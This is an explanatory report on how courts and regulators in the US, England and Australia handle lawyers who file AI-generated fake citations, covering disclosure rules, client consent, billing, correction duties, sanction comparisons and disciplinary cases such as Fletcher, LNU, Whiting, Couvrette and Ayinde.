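### Whether disclosure leads to more checking

Payne's case is the strongest argument for disclosure. If the prosecutor's draft order had included a note that AI helped write it, the judge or a clerk might have looked up some of the citations. A disclosure rule can also make lawyers pause before filing, and it warns people without lawyers, who may never have heard that chatbots invent cases. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* notes that a statewide law is also more uniform than separate orders from individual judges.

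Disclosing AI use helps a judge only if it separates risky filings from safe ones, and it does this badly once most lawyers use AI. Suppose a court receives 10,000 filings, and 100 of them, all prepared with AI, cite an invented case. If lawyers used AI for only 500 filings and always disclosed it, one in five disclosed filings would cite an invented case, and a clerk could reasonably check them all. If they used AI for 7,000, only 1.4% of the disclosed filings would cite one, hardly more than the 1% of all filings that do.

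Dishonesty makes this worse. If half of the 100 careless filers kept quiet and every careful AI user disclosed, 0.7% of the disclosed filings would contain an invented case, against 1.6% of the rest. A judge who concentrated on the disclosed filings would be checking those less likely to contain an invented case, and treating honest lawyers with suspicion for telling the truth. These numbers are hypothetical, but it is realistic to assume that careless filers would disclose less often, since a lawyer who doesn't check citations may well not read the court's AI rules.

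It is hard to measure how many filers comply, because undisclosed AI use usually comes to light only when something else goes wrong. The known failures are therefore a biased sample, but they show that some filers ignore these rules. The lawyers in *Hussein* and *Ko* left out the required statements. In unproven charges, the State Bar of California accuses Omid Emile Khalifeh of ignoring a court's standing order on AI disclosure and of citing false or irrelevant authorities, according to Captain Compliance, which credits the Los Angeles Times.

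Disclosure rules may also discourage people from using helpful tools. Commenters raised this concern about the Fifth Circuit's proposal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024). In Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, scholars worry that judges' orders on AI also create barriers for people who represent themselves. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have no help other than AI, and requiring an extra certificate adds another ground for striking their filing.

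A certificate about citations avoids most of these problems. It applies equally to a lawyer who used AI and one who copied from an old brief, nobody has to decide whether a spelling checker counts as AI, and a judge can test it by looking up the cases. Rodriguez and Grossman's version would have worked this way. Such a certificate is still only as reliable as the person who signs it, as LoDuca's affidavit showed. The argument that existing duties suffice is right about what the law requires but less persuasive about how people behave, because a short question at filing may prompt a lawyer who last thought about Rule 11 at law school to check the citations. The benefit is probably small, but adding one sentence to a filing takes little effort.

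### When clients have to be told

Clients and judges have different reasons for wanting to know whether a lawyer used AI. The client's confidential information may be entered into the tool, and the client pays for the work and is affected by the result.

American lawyers have no general duty to tell clients about every use of AI. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, whether they must do so depends on the circumstances. Lawyers must answer truthfully if the client asks, and must tell the client if their agreement or the client's own guidelines require it. They must also consult the client if the output will influence a significant decision in the case. For example, a lawyer who relies on an AI tool's estimate of the chance of winning to recommend a settlement should tell the client where the estimate came from. A lawyer who only used the tool to tidy up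 the covering letter normally doesn't need to mention it.

The opinion is stricter about confidential information. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering it into a tool that learns from users' input, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer has to explain why the tool would help, what information would go into it, and how that information might reach other people. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574* notes that even with a closed tool, a client's guidelines may require consent or forbid AI entirely.

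Client consent may soon matter less in California. SB 574's restriction on entering confidential information has no exception for clients who agree. The State Bar's May guidance lets clients consent to a risky tool, but from January the statute appears to forbid entering the information if outsiders could access it. Oakland Privacy, a group that supported the bill, argued that consent is "somewhat irrelevant" because people in a lawsuit are under pressure. The restriction also protects witnesses and opponents, who have no chance to consent.

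Court filings are normally public, so when a lawyer has to disclose AI use in a brief, both the client and the other side can read about it. Lawyers would be wise to discuss it with the client first, especially if the client has asked them not to use AI.

### Billing for time that AI saved

California lawyers may not charge hourly fees for time that AI saved, according to the California Lawyers Association. More generally, under Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time actually spent.

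Suppose a lawyer who charges $400 an hour uses AI to draft a motion that would take ten hours by hand, spending one hour on prompts and editing and two on checking the sources. The bill is $1,200, not $4,000, and the lawyer may not add the seven hours saved or hide them behind a vague description of the work. The client gets nearly all the benefit, which gives the lawyer a motive to keep quiet about the tool. A client who knows about it can ask why a routine motion still took ten hours.

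Clients are less likely to notice the saving under a flat fee, because they never see the hours. The opinion warns that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable if AI made the work much quicker. This is hard to apply because a lawyer might have set the fee before knowing how much checking the draft would need, and part of a flat fee pays for taking that risk.

SB 574 could push legal fees back up. ComplexDiscovery reports that Farella Braun + Martel, analyzing an earlier version of the bill, argued that a personal verification rule stops the signing lawyer from leaving citation checks to junior staff. At ten minutes a citation, checking a 40-citation brief would cost the client $1,000 if a paralegal did it at $150 an hour, and about $2,670 if the lawyer did it at $400 an hour.

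## Correcting an error, and how courts set the penalty

William Rounds, a California immigration lawyer, found two false citations in his firm's brief while preparing to argue an asylum case in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The judges had not yet asked about the citations, and the government's lawyers had answered the brief without noticing anything wrong. According to the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), his colleague Mike Sethi, who had signed the brief, then asked the court to let him fix two "typographical errors" by replacing "Eduardo v. Garland" with *Udo v. Garland* and "Lay v. Holder" with *Lai v. Holder*. The real cases had different volume and page numbers and did not support Sethi's points. He also did not mention two false quotations in the same brief.

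At the hearing, Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI. Under further questioning, he conceded that it was possible. An unlicensed law graduate had written the brief, and no lawyer had read the cases it cited. The clients won anyway, but the court fined Rounds and Sethi $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges attributed the severity to the lawyers' repeated lack of candour. They wrote that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the AI use and apologised when they first asked to correct the brief.

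### What to do after finding an error

The duty of candour requires lawyers to correct their false statements to a court, and *LNU* and other rulings show fairly clearly how to do so.

1. Tell the court and the other side immediately. The lawyer should identify the false passages, say whether each is an invention or a misstatement, and explain how it got there, including any use of AI. A lawyer who does not yet know the cause should say so, because the Ninth Circuit held that candour includes admitting uncertainty.

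2. Check the rest of the document against the original sources. This should not delay the first notice, which can be short.

3. Withdraw or correct the argument as well as the citation. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the Oregon winery case, the lead lawyer deleted 15 invented cases but left in the legal claims they had supported. In one place he removed only the quotation marks from a fabricated passage, according to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a detailed account by a legal data company. The judge called this an attempted cover-up.

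4. Search other filings. "Eduardo v. Garland" also appeared in a brief that Sethi had filed for a different client. He corrected that one by listing two "errors" and the cases that should have been there, without saying that the originals did not exist. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not enough, because swapping in a real case does not withdraw the earlier claim that the invented one was real.

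5. Tell the client. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481, from 2018, requires this if an error is reasonably likely to harm a current client, or is serious enough that the client might reasonably want a new lawyer. An invented case in a filed brief would usually qualify. The client may also need independent advice, since the lawyer now has a personal interest in playing the problem down.

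6. Answer the court's questions fully. Judges often ask who wrote the document, whether that person used AI, and how anyone checked it. Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, held that such questions do not intrude on confidential legal advice or a lawyer's private working papers.

The Ninth Circuit saw "no upside" to denying AI use, since citing an invented case breaches the same rules whatever its source. That is true once a judge has started asking questions, but before then a lawyer who keeps quiet may escape detection, as Sethi nearly did when the government missed his invented cases. The duty to correct is therefore most demanding for lawyers whose errors nobody else has found.

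Lawyers who are honest about an error sometimes avoid any penalty. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that in *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, an Oregon firm satisfied the court by promptly acknowledging two fake AI-generated citations and taking remedial steps without being told to.

### How Heather Hersh answered the Fifth Circuit

In *Fletcher v. Experian*, Hersh was appealing sanctions against her colleague Shawn Jaffer and their firm. A trial judge in Texas had ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees for suing without a proper investigation. Several of the false quotations in Hersh's brief concerned the rules for punishing lawyers. She also wrote that nobody had served a formal Rule 11 motion, although one of the defendants had served one at least 21 days before filing it.

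In December 2025 the Fifth Circuit listed 21 suspect passages and asked Hersh how she had verified them. She replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and had believed they were accurate. The judges did not believe her and sent more questions.

Hersh then named six sources, and Elrod checked each one. Google Scholar has no case summaries. CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw do, but none of their summaries contained the false quotations. The other two, Casetext and vLex, are AI products, so if the errors came from them, Hersh's first answer had been misleading. Hersh now admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. She did not say what steps she had taken to verify the brief's factual claims, and the court concluded that she had taken none. She also could not explain how a case database had led her to misstate facts about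 her own case. Elrod thought Hersh had probably also used AI to write her first reply to the court.

The judges accepted that Hersh had learned of the errors only from their order. If she had found them earlier, she would have had to alert the court at once and ask to file a corrected brief.

Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser penalty than $2,500 if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Under an earlier Fifth Circuit decision, a warning may be enough for an unintentional first offence if the lawyer has already recognised the mistake and apologised. But this was not Hersh's first offence, as a magistrate judge in Texas had found in 2025 that she acted recklessly in another case. He spared her a fine and said he trusted that she had learned the importance of diligence and candour. So even a frank answer might not have reduced the penalty to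 a warning.

Sixteen days after *Fletcher*, a federal judge in Louisiana, in the same circuit, fined a lawyer who had been frank about his error. Kenneth Mayeaux had used ChatGPT to draft an emergency motion to stop a client's deportation, which he filed the morning after the client called. He knew the tool could invent cases but did not fully check its output. He took responsibility, corrected the error and proposed a $1,000 fine. In *Kattom v. Bondi*, Edwards (2026) commended his honesty and imposed that fine, on condition that Mayeaux pay it himself and not through his firm.

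Being evasive, where Mayeaux was honest, seems to have cost Hersh about $1,500 more, though the courts and the errors were different. That is a weak financial reason to admit an error. Rounds and Sethi lost six months of work in the Ninth Circuit, which is a much larger loss.

### When carelessness is enough

US federal courts can punish a false citation on several legal grounds, only some of which put an honest but careless lawyer at risk.

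| Legal basis | Is carelessness enough? | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, when the other side asks | Yes | Whatever is needed to deter a repeat, including payment of the other side's fees |
| Rule 11, when the judge acts alone | Yes in some courts; New York's federal courts require bad faith | A penalty paid to the court, or a non-financial order |
| Inherent power | Usually not; the court must find bad faith or something close to it | Fines, fees, removal from the case, or the end of the case |
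| Section 1927 of title 28 of the US Code | No; some courts require bad faith and others accept recklessness | The extra costs and fees that the lawyer caused |
| Appellate Rule 38 | Yes | The other side's losses, including fees, and up to double its costs |
| Appellate Rule 46 | It can be, if serious | Suspension, disbarment or other discipline, including a fine |

Rule 11 applies in trial courts. Its 21-day grace period is meant to get bad filings withdrawn at little expense. Correcting the filing within that period blocks the other side's motion, but the judge can still act without one after issuing a show-cause order. Judge Edwards did so in *Kattom*, and his order contains no finding of bad faith.

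Inherent power is the authority that courts have simply because they are courts. It fills gaps in the written rules, such as Rule 11's exclusion of discovery disputes. Because this power is so broad, judges normally need to find bad faith before using it. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla explained that bad faith includes conscious avoidance, which means choosing not to check something one knows is probably false. A warning therefore matters, because a lawyer's first unchecked brief may be merely careless, but it is hard to call a second one careless after a judge has complained about the first.

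In *Whiting*, Bush set out a three-part test that looks stricter. The claim must be at least partly meritless, and the lawyer must have known or had reason to know this and have had an improper motive. Bush found an improper motive partly because the lawyers had tried to win with law that did not exist. On that reasoning, almost any invented citation could show bad faith, and requiring it would protect nobody. The lawyers' refusal to explain themselves was better evidence.

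Section 1927 covers lawyers who "unreasonably and vexatiously" multiply the proceedings, so it fits a lawyer who prolongs a dispute by defending fake cases better than one who makes a single bad filing. The Fifth Circuit held that it did not cover Jaffer's original lawsuit in *Fletcher* because the false allegations had come to light early.

Rule 38 deals with frivolous appeals. Bush divided these into appeals that are frivolous as filed, because no argument could have succeeded, and appeals that are frivolous as argued, because the lawyer misused the law or the facts. An appeal with a respectable argument can therefore become frivolous if the lawyer supports it with invented cases. Rule 38 does not require intent, but it allows the court to award money only to the other side. To fine the lawyers as well, Bush had to use the court's inherent power, which required a finding of bad faith. Rule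 46 covers "conduct unbecoming" a member of the court's bar, which can include a serious misjudgement as well as dishonesty. Elrod relied on both Rule 46 and inherent power in *Fletcher*.

### Penalties compared

*Whiting*, one of the harshest rulings, grew out of lawsuits over a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. The Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in briefs by Van Irion and Russ Egli. When the court ordered them to provide copies of the cases and an explanation, they replied that the order was void because the court's clerk had signed it, and accused the judges of harassment. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog points out that the judges never established whether the pair had used AI.

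In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow were defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. One of them added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them. The lawyers admitted the problem and apologised. Judge Anna Manasco thought fines and public embarrassment were not deterring lawyers, so she removed all three from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar.

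In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson* (2025), a Florida lawyer kept filing invented citations in related lawsuits after the other side had pointed some out. The judge dismissed four of the suits, although the plaintiffs could file them again. The fee awards against the lawyer totaled $85,567.75, according to Vaquill.

| Case | Errors | Response when caught | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Green Building* | Two fake citations | Prompt admission and voluntary remedies | None |
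| *Kattom* | Invented cases and false quotations in one filing | Full admission | $1,000 |
| *Fletcher* | 16 false quotations and five misstatements | Evasive answers about AI | $2,500 |
| *LNU* | Two invented cases, plus false quotations and misrepresented authorities | Called the invented cases typos and denied using AI | $2,500 each; six-month suspension |
| *Johnson* | Invented citations in two motions | Admission and apology | Removal from the case and public reprimand; no fine |
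| *Flycatcher* | 13 invented cases and eight false quotations, then more in two later filings | Shifting explanations | Client lost by default; lawyer later ordered to pay nearly $39,000 |
| *ByoPlanet* | Invented citations across related lawsuits | Repeated them after a warning | $85,567.75; four suits dismissed |
| *Whiting* | More than two dozen fakes and misrepresentations in three appeals | Refused to answer | $15,000 each, all the other side's fees, and double costs |
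| *Couvrette* | 15 invented cases and eight false quotations | Attempted cover-up | $110,204.38 across two lawyers; claims dismissed |

Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* puts the total in *Whiting* at more than $100,000.

### What explains the spread

Legal fees account for most of the difference between small and large totals. In *Couvrette* they made up $94,704.38, or 86% of the total. The *ByoPlanet* lawyer had to pay only fees. In April 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York put the usual range of sanctions at $1,500 to $5,000. Opposing lawyers have since learned they can ask for the cost of dealing with faked cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

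Judges treat candour as a reason for leniency, and an early admission also keeps the total down by ending the argument before the other side has run up large legal fees. The judges in Hersh's case fined her for misleading them, but the other side did not have to spend months fighting about it, whereas the dispute in *Couvrette* lasted for most of 2025. Some of the apparent reward for honesty may therefore just reflect shorter disputes.

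*Johnson* shows that honesty does not guarantee a light penalty. In *Wadsworth*, the court gave the drafter credit for being candid, promptly withdrawing the motions and paying the other side's fees, but still fined him and removed him from the case. Published rulings may make judges look harsher than they are, because a court may never write a decision about a mistake that a lawyer quietly corrects.

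Repeating the error after a warning seems to affect the penalty more than the number of errors does. In the worst example, Oregon's Supreme Court asked the people bringing a case to explain fabricated citations. They blamed an AI service and acknowledged the strain on the courts. Less than 12 hours later, according to the State of Oregon, they filed another document with more fabrications. The court dismissed the whole proceeding.

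Courts also consider past conduct. Irion and Egli had both been in trouble before for misleading courts, and in *Whiting* they were appealing earlier sanctions orders. Bush also said that smaller fines had plainly been inadequate. Other judges have been reluctant to punish lawyers harshly without first warning them. In *McCarthy v. DEA*, a federal appeals court only reprimanded a lawyer who had been cavalier about his errors, because it had never cautioned lawyers about unchecked AI research. A dissenting judge thought no lawyer should need that warning, according to the New York State Bar Association.

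#### A price for each error

The Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) tried to make penalties more predictable in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio*. It set fines of $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. The higher fine for false quotations makes some sense because they are harder to catch. The judge in *Couvrette* used these amounts to calculate the lead lawyer's $15,500 fine for 15 invented cases and eight false quotations.

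At the same rates, Hersh would have owed about $20,000 for 16 false quotations and four misstatements of law, but she paid an eighth of that. Mayeaux's proposed $1,000 penalty would have covered two invented cases and no false quotations. Lawyers who make similar errors can therefore pay very different amounts depending on where they file.

The *Couvrette* judge worried that lawyers would treat a fixed fine as a business cost and decide that handing their research to a chatbot was worth the risk, so he added the other side's fees. A strict formula also leaves no room to credit honesty. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*, the same appeals court calculated a minimum fine of $16,500 but capped it at $10,000. It considered the lawyer's detailed explanation, his new office procedures, and his having responded before the court published its fine amounts.

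Sanctioned lawyers do not always pay. By June 2026, the lead lawyer in *Couvrette* had not paid the $15,500 he owed, and the judge ordered him to show why he should not be held in contempt. The following month, the lawyer asked the court to drop the sanctions and said that he had never used AI.

### When the client pays

A sanction can harm the client more than the lawyer. In *Flycatcher*, Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many companies accused of trademark infringement. He misquoted *Mata* in his apology for his first brief, then submitted another brief with another invented case while waiting for a hearing on his earlier filings. Failla entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence, and only the damages remained to be decided.

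Before ending a case as a punishment, federal judges in New York consider five things:

- whether the misconduct was in bad faith
- how much it harmed the other side
- whether there was a pattern
- whether and when the lawyer corrected it
- whether more is likely

Failla found that all five pointed towards default. But her reasons concern Feldman, and the opinion describes nothing that Affable itself did wrong. She relied on *Link v. Wabash Railroad*, a 1962 Supreme Court decision under which parties are bound by what their lawyers do.

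That rule can be defended because clients choose their lawyers, and if they never suffered for a lawyer's misconduct, the other side would have to bear the delay and expense instead. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable might also recover its loss by suing Feldman for malpractice. But a client usually can't tell whether a citation is real, which is partly why people hire lawyers. A malpractice claim also takes time and money, and the lawyer may be unable to pay. Failla said that she had considered lesser penalties, but removing Feldman and giving Affable time to find another lawyer would also have protected the court from him. The Sixth Circuit did much the same in *Farris*, where it replaced Steven Howe and ordered new briefs.

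Dismissal is easier to defend in *Couvrette*, where the other side offered evidence that the main plaintiff, Joanne Couvrette, had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. Neither she nor her lawyer contradicted it, and the judge wrote that their silence "speaks volumes", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. He dismissed her claims permanently.

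The judge could not fine Couvrette, though. Rule 11 protects clients who have lawyers from financial penalties for bad legal arguments, since the lawyer is supposed to know the law. It still allows a court to dismiss their claims, so Couvrette was protected from a fine of perhaps a few thousand dollars but could lose a claim for $12 million.

Many judges try to keep the penalty away from the client. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota case, Miller (2025) fined a lawyer $1,000 and specified that the penalty fell on him "and not his client". Bush chose not to sanction Glenn Whiting because there was no evidence that he had taken part. Judges can also disagree about the penalty within a single case. In *Ibach v. Stewart*, the Supreme Court of Alabama dismissed an appeal because of extensive hallucinations, but some of its members thought this too harsh.

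Striking a brief is less severe than ending the case, but it can still hurt the client. In *Ringo*, the Oregon court struck the brief and asked why the appeal should not go ahead without one from that side. If the appeal had gone ahead that way, the judges would have had only the other side's written arguments. A fairer approach is to strike the false brief and give the client a short deadline to file a new one, preferably from a different lawyer, with the first lawyer paying for the delay. Ending the case makes more sense when the client took part or keeps using the same lawyer after learning what happened.

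### What the other side should do

Opposing lawyers are well placed to catch fakes because they have to answer the arguments, but they sometimes miss them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California case about fabricated quotations, the Court of Appeal refused the other side's request for legal fees because its lawyers had not told the court about the fakes and seemed to have learned of them only when the court raised the matter.

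This refusal seems right for the cost of discovering fakes, since the other side had not discovered any, but less obviously right for the ordinary cost of answering a brief built on invented quotations. In *Whiting*, the city's lawyers raised their doubts in a footnote, which prompted the court's investigation, and Bush awarded the city all its fees for three appeals. Bloomberg Government reports that in Illinois a law firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that had found their fake citations.

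Joel MacMull handled the false citations in *Flycatcher* well. He represented a co-defendant of Feldman's client. On 22 June 2025 he emailed Feldman a list of the citations and gave him until the next afternoon to withdraw the brief and explain himself to the court. Feldman replied that he would fix the citations and asked MacMull to check his new draft. MacMull refused to check it but gave him an extra day. Feldman then falsely claimed that he had already told the court, and on 26 June MacMull wrote to the judge.

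Failla later allowed him to claim his fees for bad faith and under section 1927. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that Feldman still gave the lawyers who had uncovered the problem the "runaround" when they tried to collect, and that the judge ordered him to pay them nearly $39,000.

A lawyer who wants fees under Rule 11 must normally serve a motion and wait 21 days before filing it. During that time, the judge may read the false brief or even decide the case based on it. Writing to the judge within days is better for everyone else, but a lawyer who does so may then have to prove bad faith to recover those fees, as MacMull had to. Courts could fix this by awarding the reasonable cost of finding and reporting fakes whenever a lawyer reports them promptly.

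Some judges now treat reporting AI misuse as a duty. According to the New York State Bar Association, the judge in *Billups*, the Mississippi case about the associate who used Grok, said that opposing counsel should have raised the hallucinations and that she expected all parties to flag AI misuse in future. Clients who did nothing wrong must then pay for their lawyers' checking unless the court orders someone else to pay.

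### People without lawyers

Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves. It requires an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances, so judges can make allowances for someone with no legal training or paid research database, but they do not always excuse invented cases. In *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services*, a federal judge in Mississippi ordered a self-represented man to pay what Amazon had spent responding to his fabricated citations. In *Matter of Julien v. Arthur*, a child custody case, a New York appeals court held that filing an AI-generated brief containing false information without checking it is frivolous conduct, even for someone without a lawyer.

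Rule 11 is in one respect harder on people who represent themselves than on clients with lawyers. It bars judges from fining a party for bad legal arguments only if that party has a lawyer. The judge could not fine Couvrette for the invented cases in her brief, but could have done so if she had filed the same brief without a lawyer.

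## Professional discipline after the court case

A judge who finds a false citation can report the lawyer to the regulator that issued their licence. The judge deals with one case, whereas the regulator decides whether the lawyer should keep working for other clients. That decision can take more than a year, and most lawyers keep practising while they wait.

### How a referral becomes a charge

In the United States, each state licenses its own lawyers. A judge's referral goes to the state bar or a disciplinary office, which also takes complaints from clients and opponents. Investigators ask the lawyer for an explanation, then close the case, settle it with training or a private warning, or bring charges. A panel or disciplinary judge hears the charges, and the state's supreme court usually makes the final decision. Most states require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than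 the "more likely than not" standard used in ordinary civil cases.

Some judges recommend a specific disciplinary outcome. In *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, a federal judge in Alabama recommended in March 2026 that the state bar find a lawyer incompetent to practise law, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. On the same day, in *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, another federal court in Alabama suspended a lawyer for three months and referred him to the licensing authorities. The suspension covered only that court's district, so he could still practise elsewhere until the authorities acted.

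England and Wales have separate regulators for solicitors, who advise clients and prepare cases, and barristers, who mostly argue cases in court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) can rebuke or fine a solicitor on its own, but only the independent Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal can suspend a solicitor or strike them off. The Bar Standards Board (BSB) likewise takes serious charges against barristers to an independent tribunal. Both regulators have to prove only that the misconduct more likely than not happened.

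Regulators also have to show that the breach was serious, so a mistyped case number would not count as misconduct. The Court of Appeal held in 2026 that a breach of the solicitors' rules is misconduct only if competent and reputable solicitors would think it serious enough, as the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal explained in *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026).

| Severity | US states | Solicitors, England and Wales | Barristers, England and Wales |
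|---|---|---|---|
| No public penalty | Dismissal, training or a private warning | No action or a letter of advice | No action or advice |
| Penalty without loss of work | Public reprimand | Rebuke or fine | Warning, reprimand or fine |
| Restricted work | Probation, often under supervision | Conditions on practice | Conditions on practice |
| Temporary loss of licence | Suspension | Suspension | Suspension |
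| Loss of licence | Disbarment | Striking off | Disbarment |

### *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*

The leading English judgment, from June 2025, deals with two unrelated cases. In the first, a homeless man named Frederick Ayinde challenged Haringey council in London for not giving him temporary housing. Haringey Law Centre represented him and instructed Sarah Forey, a very junior barrister. Her written argument cited five cases that did not exist.

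When the council's lawyers asked about the citations, they received a reply dismissing the problem as "minor citation errors". Forey later said that she kept a "box of cases" and had "dragged one into a document", according to Lawyers Weekly's *Fake citations, real consequences*. She denied using AI, but Mr Justice Ritchie did not accept her account. He made wasted costs orders of £2,000 each against Forey and the law centre, requiring them to pay for expense that their own conduct had caused. He also referred both to their regulators, according to 11KBW (2025), the barristers' chambers that represented the law centre at the next hearing.

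In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million. Documents filed on his behalf cited 45 authorities, of which 18 did not exist. Al-Haroun had found them himself using AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, had relied on this research without checking it.

Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson heard the two cases together under the Hamid jurisdiction, the court's inherent power to regulate its own procedures and enforce lawyers' duties to it, as they explain in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). They listed what a court can do about false citations:

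- admonish the lawyer publicly
- make an ordinary costs order
- make a wasted costs order
- strike out the case
- refer the lawyer to a regulator
- start contempt proceedings, which can end in prison
- refer the lawyer to the police

Courts refer lawyers to the police in the worst cases, where a lawyer has deliberately tried to pervert the course of justice. Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so carelessness is not enough. The judges ruled out contempt for Hussain because he had not realised that the cases were fake.

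Forey's case was harder because the judges thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and either could amount to contempt. They still chose not to start proceedings, because she was very junior, Ritchie had already publicly criticised and referred her, and a contempt hearing would not be a good way to answer the open questions about her training and supervision. They said their leniency was not a precedent, and referred Forey, Hussain and the law centre's solicitor to the regulators.

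A regulator is better placed than a contempt court to examine who should have been supervising a new barrister. But the judges' choice also meant that the most serious suspicion, that she had lied to a court, would be dealt with more slowly.

Under the judgment, a reference to the regulator is "likely to be appropriate" when a lawyer puts false citations before a court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Misuse of AI* (2026) quotes this wording.

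The judges also wanted "practical and effective measures" from heads of chambers and managing partners, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts*. In future hearings of this kind, courts will ask whether those leaders met their responsibilities (New Law Journal, *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases*, 2025). The judges did not say what measures would be enough. A managing partner can order staff to check citations, but a head of chambers leads mostly self-employed barristers and has much less control over their work.

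The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, soon applied the judgment to Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman, a barrister who had cited a case invented by ChatGPT and then failed to admit it. It referred him to the BSB but did not refer him to the police or start contempt proceedings, because he had not known that such tools could invent authorities (Legal Futures' *Barrister referred to BSB for misleading tribunal with ChatGPT*). Ignorance becomes a less credible excuse as more cases are published. It also protects a lawyer only from contempt, because using a tool without knowing its best-known fault is itself a failure of competence.

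### What the English regulators did next

The BSB published guidance on AI in May 2026, eleven months after the judgment. The SRA issued a warning notice in August. It had received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, and several investigations were still open (Dino, 2026, *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors*). Some reports came from senior judges and some from solicitors reporting themselves.

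The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal heard its first case about a lawyer's use of AI on 29 July 2026. That case did not involve either of the solicitors from the June 2025 judgment, so nearly fourteen months after the High Court referred them, neither had faced a tribunal hearing over the false citations. There appears to be no published tribunal decision about Forey either.

Meanwhile, courts kept referring new cases. According to Law Gazette, the Upper Tribunal referred two immigration solicitors and held that having junior staff do the work was no excuse. Fake citations had become so common that the claim form for judicial review now requires lawyers to sign a statement that the authorities they cite exist. In *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, a judge referred two solicitors and their firm to the SRA (Solicitor News' *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations*).

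The BSB has admitted that it is missing its targets for handling complaints on time. It received 1,143 reports about barristers between April and September 2025, a rise of 24% (Legal Futures' *Reports to BSB about barrister conduct jump by 24%*). One factor is that people now use AI to write complaints, according to Legal IT Insider's *Bar Standards Board sees influx of AI-generated complaints against barristers*. The regulator therefore has to investigate misconduct involving AI while AI-written complaints slow its investigations.

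### Completed decisions

#### Colorado, 2023

Zachariah Crabill was one of the first American lawyers to be suspended over his use of ChatGPT. A client hired him to write a motion to set aside a judgment, a type of motion he had never written. He filed it in May 2023, citing cases he had not read. Before the hearing he realised the citations were bad, but he did not tell the judge or withdraw the motion. When the judge questioned the citations, he blamed a legal intern. Six days later, he admitted that he had used ChatGPT.

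In November 2023, Colorado's disciplinary judge approved an agreed suspension of a year and a day for Crabill, for breaching the rules on competence, diligence, candour and honesty. He had to serve 90 days, and the rest would lapse if he completed two years of probation. The case took only about six months, partly because he did not contest it.

#### Victoria, 2025

In July 2024, a solicitor in the Australian state of Victoria gave a family court judge a list of cases produced by legal software. The judge could not find them because they did not exist. The solicitor apologised and paid the other side's wasted costs, but the judge still referred him.

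In August 2025, the Victorian Legal Services Board changed the terms of the solicitor's practising certificate. He may no longer run his own practice or handle clients' money. For two years he must work as a supervised employee, and he and his supervisor must report to the board every quarter. The board used its licensing powers, without a disciplinary tribunal, and the process took thirteen months. The new terms have an advantage over a fine or a short suspension because someone else now has to look at his work.

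#### England, 2026

Abhishek Kumar was a registered foreign lawyer, a category for people who qualified abroad and work alongside English solicitors. The SRA brought him before the tribunal because a criminal court had convicted him of employing one of his immigration clients, who he knew had no right to work. Kumar represented himself and wrote his defence with AI.

The SRA's barrister found problems with four authorities in it. For example, Kumar cited *SRA v Day* on how to set a proportionate penalty, but the court in that case had not considered penalties. On 8 April 2026 the SRA told him about the errors and pointed him to *Ayinde*. He apologised by email the next day. He had used AI to write the email too, and it contained more false material, including the word "prosecutor" quoted from a judgment that does not contain it. He admitted this on 13 April and said he lacked the expertise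 to verify what the tool produced.

Kumar argued that *Ayinde* applied to solicitors and that he was neither a solicitor nor in practice. He also said he was ill. The tribunal held that he was still a regulated lawyer and found his medical evidence insufficient. It found that he had breached his duties to uphold the administration of justice and public trust, to act with integrity, and not to mislead a court. It also found that he had broken the rule that submissions must be properly arguable, but only with respect to the two cases he had cited for points they did not support. The SRA did not allege dishonesty.

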